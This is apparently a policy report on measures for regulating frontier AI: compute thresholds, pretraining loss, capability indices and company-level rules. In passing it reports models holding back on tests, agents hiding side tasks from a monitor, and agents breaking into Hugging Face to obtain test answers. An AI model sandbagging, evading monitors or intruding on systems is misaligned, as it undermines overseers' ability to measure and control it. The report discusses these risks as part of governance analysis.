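Distributed training, in which developers spread one run over several sites, makes clusters harder to detect. It used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly over very fast links. *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so the method doesn't yet defeat cluster rules. But a rule that covers only machines with links faster than 100 or 300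 gigabits per second would not count the separate sites as one cluster. The November rule handles this better because it combines data centers that share work through digital links.

Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, since a large model has to fit in memory while it trains. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for the data traffic from a distributed training run, though a skilled developer might disguise it.

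### Does a lead in chips give a lead in models?

Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than American ones, yet their best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading US models. Critics of export controls see that as proof that the controls have failed.

A gap of several months is also about what we would expect if chips mattered a lot. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that effective compute at the frontier grows 26-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the training compute would trail by ln(10) ÷ ln(26) years, or a little over eight months. If progress has since doubled in speed, as METR found at Anthropic, the same disadvantage would mean a gap of about four months.

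The gap in months is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast the frontier is moving. Distillation also complicates the comparison, because a distilled model can score well even if its developer could not make the next advance.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains why a leader can stay ahead while everyone else catches up with its past models. Better efficiency has an "access effect", which lets more people afford a given level of capability, and a "performance effect", which gives everyone more capability from the same budget, including the developers with the most chips.

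Suppose a leading lab trains with 10^26 FLOP and a restricted one with 10^24, and both become six times as efficient. The restricted lab can now build models that used to take 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the leader can build models that used to take 6 × 10^26, so its hundredfold advantage remains. The leader will usually find a new dangerous ability first, which gives governments some time to prepare before other developers can reach it. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore want the largest developers to share what they learn about emerging risks, and governments to build defenses early.

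The argument assumes that the leader keeps spending more and that the new methods reach both sides. But a lab with many chips can also test more ideas. If software progress is proportional to R&D compute raised to the power 0.45, as in Tadepalli's model, a lab with a tenth of the experimental compute improves its methods just over a third as fast, unless it can copy others.

A more serious doubt is whether the leader's extra compute keeps buying anything useful. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will eventually come close to the best models because returns to compute diminish. They use a scaling law for pretraining loss with a fixed floor, like that of Hoffmann's group:

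**loss = 1.7 + 1070 × compute^−0.155**

The table applies their equation to two developers, starting from 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Both spend $1,000 on training in the first year. One keeps spending that amount, while the leader multiplies its budget by 3.57 each year. For both, compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year.

| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
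|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader spends far more. With the weaker returns to compute in the 2020 scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years. If the model is right, the performance effect fades and the access effect outweighs it.

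There are reasons to doubt that this applies to a dispute over chips. The model assumes that a small developer with a budget of about 10^20 FLOP gets the full benefit of every algorithmic improvement, but Gundlach's own experiments on scale-dependence call this into question. The loss floor also describes how well a model can predict a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning trains models on tasks where they can go beyond human examples, and the paper leaves open whether its conclusion holds there.

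A small gap in loss may also matter more than it looks. By the paper's formula, the number of tokens an ideal judge needs to tell with 95 percent confidence which of two models predicts text better is about 2.65 divided by the gap. That is 30 tokens at year 10 and about 80, roughly a paragraph, at year 15. If two models compete directly, as when one attacks a network that the other defends, a consistent edge of that size could decide the outcome.

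The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap in scores between the best model overall and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens narrowed remarkably fast. When they fixed model size instead of price, as a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap looked constant or even growing, though they call that data inconclusive. The first result is good news for users of cheap models, but it is weaker evidence of who can train one.

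Chips also limit how widely a country can use a model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while one copy can run on a few. If a copy needs eight chips, the 80,000 or so that Nvidia sold to China last quarter could run 10,000 copies at once. A country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI hackers or researchers and let each work longer on a problem. AISI's cybersecurity results suggest that longer runs matter too.

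Export controls seem to slow a rival's progress by months and to limit how much it can do with its models. They are a reasonable way for a government to keep a lead in the total amount of AI work its country can do, but a poor way to permanently prevent a rival from gaining a particular ability. A government that relies on them for that should plan for the controls to fail within a year or two of the ability's first appearance.

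### When unmonitored hardware would be enough

A worldwide training cap is harder to enforce because it must stop everyone from exceeding it, including people with only a few chips. Barnett writes that it would require states to ban runs above the cap, move all sizable groups of chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. States could still run existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous.

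The system fails once someone can train a dangerous model on hardware that nobody monitors. The paper doesn't give a date for this, and warns that governments may not recognize the point of no return until they have passed it. But the formula used earlier for erosion gives a rough answer:

**years left = ln(compute needed today ÷ compute available on unmonitored hardware) ÷ ln(g)**

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. Sixteen H100s, the most that the treaty draft leaves unmonitored, can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at their rated speed. An Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming chip can perform 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year.

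| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one gaming chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 6× | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 20× | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 60× | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Chips that work at a third of their rated speed add about seven months at the sixfold rate. The gaming-chip column is much less reliable than the 16-chip column because it extrapolates the trend over a factor of nearly 40,000. The 16-chip column extrapolates over a factor of 200, which is still a long way. Both columns assume the trend continues without a break.

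The dates also don't account for a treaty's restrictions on research, which would slow the fall in required compute if they worked. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need such restrictions. They would also be the hardest part of the treaty to verify, since a state can hide a few researchers more easily than a data center. The number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so inspectors could interview them regularly, but the interviews would stop helping if AI systems took over the research.

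Governments could delay the date by monitoring smaller clusters, though the burden would grow. Inspecting a few hundred data centers is feasible, but monitoring every group of eight or 16 chips would mean checking universities, hospitals and small companies, and eventually private homes.

Better monitoring technology might not arrive in time. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites estimates that chips with built-in operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. Even if that took only five and a half years in total, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 420-fold at the slow rate of threefold a year. Officials who want a cap to remain possible would therefore have to rely first on what inspectors can already do, such as visiting data centers and tracking chip sales.

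A training cap would not remove a dangerous model trained before the cap took effect. Developers copy a model's weights across many machines during ordinary training, and no one has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Governments would then have to monitor the clusters that can run the model, which are much smaller than those needed to train it. If the weights had leaked, the cap would not stop people from using the copies.

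## Pretraining loss and capability indices as replacement measures

Chip controls, training caps and disclosure laws all depend on compute because officials can count it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publicly discussing pretraining loss, a measure closer to what a model can do. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed that the industry set limits based on them. Jared Kaplan replied 12 days later with Anthropic's loss curve and several reasons why loss isn't enough. The other main candidate to replace compute is a capability index, a single score that combines many tests.

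Before a measure could replace compute in a rule, it would have to pass five tests:

1. It moves with capability, even when the gain comes from better methods (drift), from compute that the rule leaves out (omission) or from a method that needs very little compute (break).
2. The developer can work it out early, ideally before training starts.
3. It means the same thing at every company.
4. Someone other than the developer can check it.
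5. A developer can't cheaply change the number without changing the model's abilities.

Compute fails mainly on the first test, tracking capability, and does fairly well on the others. A replacement that tracks capability better might therefore still leave a regulator worse off if it becomes available late or if only the developer can measure it.

### How to calculate pretraining loss

When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

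**loss = −(1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of ln(probability of each correct token)**

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.15. Half of the loss comes from the last token, which had a probability of only 0.1. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain on average as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

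The text has to be held out, meaning that the model never trained on it. Otherwise the test would partly measure memory.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store an expected token in fewer bits than a surprising one. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to about 1.3 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.1. Pachocki (2026) builds on this link in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If he is right, progress in compression is the best single guide to progress in AI.

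### What OpenAI's numbers show

OpenAI measured the loss of its base models, as they stand after pretraining, on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply. The last column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave to the correct token.

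| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Window that Pachocki flags | 0.70–0.68 | 50–51% |

Loss barely moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years. It started falling again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 it was far lower, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). An unreleased internal model has an even lower loss.

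METR fitted two straight lines to the data, which meet in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. To get from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to the window that Pachocki flags, a developer would need about three years at the slower rate and five to six months at the faster one.

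The newer slope depends on a few models released over less than a year, and the fit leaves out the internal model. The lines also use release dates, and a developer can finish a base model well before releasing anything built on it. OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. According to the blog post, the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o.

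Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, partly because the test text is code and developers now train on more code than they used to. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* makes this less worrying. It measured the perplexity of models that anyone can download on mixes of web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all published after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results agreed closely. That doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI's own models, but extra code alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold change.

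### The proposal for common limits

In an earlier essay, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

His November proposal is more concrete. Developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would also agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models and how to attack each other's safety arguments before anyone uses those models. Davidmanheim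 (2026) quotes the passage in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

Pachocki did not say where the limit should be. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Hooker's complaint that no law explains why its threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 would also apply to a loss limit, since nobody has shown which abilities appear at which loss.

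Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. METR's Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. Critics focused on what happens once a limit exists.

### Where loss improves on compute

Pretraining loss captures improvements in pretraining well. If a developer finds better data or a better algorithm, its model predicts text better for the same compute, and the loss falls. By the 2020 scaling law, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute if nothing else changed, though Kaplan and McCandlish's team fitted that law to different text. A developer that reached 0.76 through better methods, with far less compute, would still report 0.76. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made the same argument, calling perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

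A developer also learns the loss fairly early. It can forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones, track it during pretraining and stop when it reaches a limit. According to Kaplan, loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A regulator could therefore require protection against theft before post-training begins, which is later than a compute-based rule could require it but earlier than a rule based on testing the finished model could.

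### The gains that loss misses

Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning on capability. To show how much this matters, Kaplan gives counterexamples that use Anthropic's capability index, where a higher score means a more capable model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
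| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on a capability index, although the two models had the same pretraining loss. For comparison, the best score on a similar index from Epoch AI has risen by about 16.6 points a year. A pretraining loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher.

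Ivanov estimated how much this matters on average. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted an equation:

**index score = constant + a × base model's loss + b × release date**

The estimate of b, the gain per year among models with the same loss, is 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at a fixed loss rose at 52 percent of the rate of the open-weight frontier. Ivanov concludes that, if his result holds for the leading labs, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

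A fixed limit on loss would therefore go out of date as well. After three years, a model just short of the limit would score about 21 points higher than one just short of it today, roughly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability at a fixed amount of training compute rose 54 percent as fast as the frontier, almost the same share as at a fixed loss. The comparison is rough because Ivanov looked only at reasoning models, which gain the most from post-training, and Ho's group used earlier data. Loss would probably do better than compute on the same set of models, but nobody has tested this.

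Pretraining loss also fails as a measure when capability stops tracking training compute. NanoProof and the Tiny Recursive Model aren't trained to predict general text, so a limit on pretraining loss would make no sense for them.

### Comparing loss between companies

Loss per token depends on how a company's tokenizer splits text. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token.

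Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,183. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.91. If the other's splits it into 1,700, its model's loss per token is 0.70, at the edge of Pachocki's window, though neither model is better than the other.

The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the passage. If the passage takes 6,000 bytes, both models have a loss of 0.197 per byte. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that the company hadn't proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment wasn't hard. Ivanov made this kind of adjustment for his 19 models.

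A harder problem is that loss also varies with the kind of text in the test, as O'Shei (2026) notes in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, which they have good reason to keep secret. Kaplan therefore thinks that outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves, not the losses themselves. Even the slopes need adjusting, because a tokenizer that produces more tokens shrinks both the loss and its yearly changes. Comparing percentage changes avoids that problem.

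Testers also have to agree on how much text to show the model at once. They usually cut a long text into overlapping windows and average the loss over them. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) shows that input length biases the result. A model has little context for the first tokens in a window, so short windows tend to raise the measured loss.

### Checking the number, and cheating on it

An outsider can't measure a company's pretraining loss through its chatbot, because the measurement requires the base model, which companies usually keep private, and the exact probability it gives each token. Ivanov could work without permission only because the models he tested were open-weight, and even then he left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine.

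Companies also have commercial reasons to hide these numbers. Pachocki wrote that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's assessment. METR could still say which findings depended on the redacted evidence, so a confidential auditor is more realistic than full publication.

Developers normally want the loss to be as low as possible. A regulatory limit based on loss reverses that incentive, and loss is easy to raise. Suppose a company alters its model to give 10 percent of the probability at every step to a meaningless token, and scales everything else down to match. The loss rises by −ln(0.9), or 0.105, so a model with a true loss of 0.65 would have a measured loss of about 0.755. The company can recover the original model simply by ignoring the meaningless token.

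An auditor would spot such a crude trick. Kaplan worries that a developer can move the number through ordinary choices, such as the training recipe or the format of the test. For instance, a company could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it afterward. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim answered that loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives unless a company sabotages it on purpose. He is probably right about a measure that companies only report, but a measure that can stop them from training has to hold up against deliberate sabotage.

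A limit could also change how companies build models. Kaplan warns that it would push development toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a good score, however the model achieves it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get the answers to a test, though nobody has shown that their training caused this. The shift would also shrink the slowdown that Ivanov calculated, because his figures come from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training.

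Stein-Perlman objects to limits on finished models, whatever the measure. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while a limit held, so capability could jump as soon as the limit ended or a rival stole the methods. He prefers a cap on compute or a required delay before release.

### How a capability index works

A capability index measures the finished model, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss leaves out. Single benchmarks tend to become so easy within one to three years that they no longer distinguish the best models, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

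The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model has one number, its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises above that as capability increases. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

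| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The formula also works in reverse:

**capability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope**

A score of 72 percent on ARC-AGI and a score of 59 percent on WeirdML are both evidence of a capability of about 150.

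Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities. Suppose model A was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B on benchmarks 2 and 3. Their scores on benchmark 2 show which model is stronger and by roughly how much. Benchmarks 1 and 3 can then be compared, although neither model was tested on both. With enough overlap among hundreds of scores, the fit places every model and benchmark on one scale. It uses only the scores, so the index assumes no link between capability and compute.

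The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports a 90 percent interval for every other model. The intervals come from a Bayesian method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

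Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for its own version of the index. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have been tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations. Anthropic's scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

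Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models made a one-off jump on the index and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat for much of that time, so a regulator relying on loss would have seen little progress from 2023 to late 2025.

### Weaknesses of an index

Saturation is a problem again at the top of the scale, where a tiny change in a score has a large effect on the index. By the reverse formula, going from 72 to 73 percent on ARC-AGI adds about 0.2 index points, while going from 98 to 99 percent adds 3.4. A perfect score would imply infinite capability, so Epoch AI treats 100 percent as 99.9. Taken alone, a perfect ARC-AGI score implies a capability of 178 with that ceiling, but 167 with a ceiling of 99 percent. Tim H (2026) raised this problem in November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive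 to how 100% scores are clipped*. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A model with an index of 174 should score 99.8 percent on ARC-AGI, so that benchmark can no longer help rank the best models.

Evaluators are struggling to write harder tests fast enough. Most tasks in METR's original time-horizon suite took human contractors eight hours or less, and even the expanded suite was nearly saturated by early 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Any law that relied on a capability index would need money for new tests every year.

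Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions and answers end up in the training data, which raises scores because the model recalls answers instead of reasoning. This mostly causes a threshold to catch models needlessly, because they look more capable than they are.

Underperformance is more dangerous because it can hide a model that the rule should cover. A model with a capability index of 160 should score about 96 percent on ARC-AGI. If it scores 72 percent because the company tested it badly or the model held back, that result implies an index of 150, about seven months behind at the frontier's usual pace. METR says that AI systems typically notice when they are being tested and can choose to behave better, and that capable models may also hold back on other tests. METR has improved its automated monitors to catch this, but a monitor can't prove that a model performed as well as it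 could.

A single score can also hide a specialized ability, as the Apple experiments on training data showed. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, replaces the single score with scores for four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent. Epoch AI itself has shown that a model's place relative to the frontier is a poor guide to its hacking ability. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security patches that hadn't reached users yet. A threshold set just below the best models' scores could easily exclude it.

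The index doesn't cover narrow systems. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, and a protein model such as RoseTTAFold can't attempt most of the benchmarks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that coverage of smaller language models is also less complete, because Epoch AI gives priority to testing frontier models. An audit of a compute threshold most needs to check those smaller models.

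An index score is also available only after training. Because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, a model's score can change without any change to the model. A law that set a threshold at 160 would have to name a fixed version of the index, which would then saturate as models improved.

### Kaplan's combination

| Test | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
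|---|---|---|---|
| Moves with capability | Misses drift, omission and break | Captures pretraining gains only | Captures what its benchmarks cover |
| Available early | Before training | During pretraining | After training |
| Comparable between companies | Mostly | Only on shared text, per byte | Yes on public tests, no on internal ones |
| Others can check it | Roughly, from cloud records | Only with the base model | Yes for released models |
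| Costly to game | Yes, with a given method | No, raising loss is cheap | No, scoring badly on purpose is cheap |

Kaplan proposes that labs track several quantities together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants Anthropic to share data with OpenAI and other developers. He says the aim is to avoid AI systems building better AI systems without human oversight, a process called recursive self-improvement. That explains his choice of measures, but a law about biological weapons or cyberattacks would also need tests of AI's abilities in those areas.

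Measuring evasion addresses a gap in Pachocki's plan. His limits would lift when monitoring improved, but loss doesn't measure how hard a particular model is to monitor. In one direct test, METR gave AI agents an ordinary task and a hidden side task, and had another model review their actions and flag any that seemed to be pursuing something else. Detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. A developer could run the same test on each new model with the monitor it uses in practice, and treat a falling detection rate as a reason to stop. Like the index, this measure could mislead if an agent held back during the test, because the agent would look easier to catch than it is.

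Pretraining loss can still help estimate a model's capability before it has an index score. Ivanov's equation explained 90 percent of the variation in scores among the open-weight models he studied, using only the base model's loss and the release date. A company could use a similar equation to predict its model's score before post-training starts, and a regulator could ask for precautions based on that prediction. The prediction would be least accurate for a company that had just found a much better way to do reinforcement learning.

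A shared loss test would make all of this easier. An independent auditor could collect text written after the models' training data ends, as Ivanov did, and run each company's base model on it under the same conditions. The auditor would measure loss per byte with a fixed input length and replace the text every year. The companies would not have to show each other their code, and the auditor could compare loss values as well as slopes.

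## Measures based on the developer, its research and the model's reach

Training compute, pretraining loss and capability indices each describe a single model. A regulator could look instead at the company that trains the models, the speed of its research, the number of people who use a model, or the incidents its models have caused. Tests for specific dangerous abilities are another option, because they apply regardless of how the developer trained the model. The five tests applied to loss and capability indices also apply to all of these measures.

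### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the fullest case for regulating companies. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (R&D) in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks counts, so spending on a bank's fraud detector would not.

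Measuring a company's total R&D spending avoids some questions about which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a count should include the part of a training run that crashed, a technique that failed, or the compute of a model that keeps learning after release. A model above the threshold might also invent a better architecture that its developer uses to train a successor below the threshold, and nobody has decided whether the law should cover that successor. The R&D budget includes all of these costs, so omissions are much less of a problem. Epoch AI also suggests organization-level rules to avoid defining particular kinds of compute.

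Spending also remains a useful measure for the largest developers when capability stops tracking training compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, but the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, a $1 billion R&D threshold would cover Anthropic even if only a thirtieth of the money went to research.

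Some dangers come from the company rather than any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. Or it might have a very capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose safety depends on how they operate every day. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately.

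Company-level duties also don't depend on what counts as a new model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its models, including unreleased ones. METR is already working this way. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it planned to assess each company as a whole. Its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, drew on internal models and nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, though these companies cooperated voluntarily.

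### Small developers, split companies and harmless spending

The main weakness of a spending threshold is that a small company can have a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They say they have no very good answer for the remaining models. Thomson, a legal model that came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on its developers' own benchmarks, cost about $40 million in total, a twenty-fifth of the proposed threshold.

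DeepSeek would be a borderline case. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's own figures imply a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so 50,000 chips would cost $876 million a year, just under the threshold before salaries. Buying them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion in the year of purchase and almost nothing on chips the next year, or $300 million a year if the cost were spread over five years. A law would have to say which method of counting applies.

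A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below $1 billion. Courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as the common-control tests in banking law. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies are at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious. Independent companies that each pay for part of a model are harder to deal with. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, so neither company's budget shows the full cost.

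The opposite problem is that the sample law could cover a company that spends a lot on harmless work. The law excludes narrow systems, but the company decides which projects are narrow. It would also cover a company that spent $1 billion on general models but ended up far behind the frontier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state before SB 53, considers thresholds based on the developer and on the model's cost, properties and impact. It cautions against generic developer-level thresholds.

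Revenue is a worse trigger than R&D spending. A new company can raise billions from investors and train a strong model before it has any revenue, while a large retailer may do no AI research at all. SB 53 reduces this problem by using revenue only to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties.

Spending figures are practical to use because companies budget in advance and financial auditors already check their accounts, although those accounts may not separate general AI research from other work. But spending figures would reveal a break only if a large developer found the new method. If Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of groups could eventually build a powerful system, almost all would be below any sensible spending threshold.

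A 2026 Lawfare article proposes an industry body, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Such a body would still need a definition of a frontier developer.

### Measuring a developer's R&D compute

A regulator could avoid the accounting questions by counting the compute a company uses for research. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion pays for 500 million chip-hours, or about 57,000 chips running all year.

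Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how to collect this number in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same records could show whether a company is above a threshold. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took and what code and data it used. Software and staff then sort the jobs into categories. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them.

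In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for research with little effect on capabilities. The rest includes idle chips and the classifiers that detect misuse.

The hardest step is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and admit that a crisp definition is difficult. As a check, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the low-capability category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that category's compute were mislabeled, the sample would include at least one mislabeled project about 96 percent of the time, but if 2 percent were, it would do so only 45 percent of the time. Someone would still have to recognize the mislabeling from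 the description.

A company could also do its research on someone else's chips. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that cheating on almost any limit on AI research means using compute that nobody monitors effectively. Dean and Larsen think that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

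An error of that size would rarely change whether a threshold covers a company, but it would matter more for a cap on research. For a company that uses 500 million chip-hours, a 6 percent error is 30 million, more than ten times what DeepSeek used to train V3.

### How much AI speeds up the research

When AI does more of a developer's research, the compute needed for a given capability may fall faster, so a regulator might want to measure that speed-up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, the capital share of R&D spending, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. The capital share should rise if AI replaces researchers, because the developer spends more of its budget on chips and less on salaries.

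These figures are useful evidence but poor triggers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls such metrics lagging proxies and asks what value would indicate too much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of staff productivity, but neither has said at what level it would limit its research.

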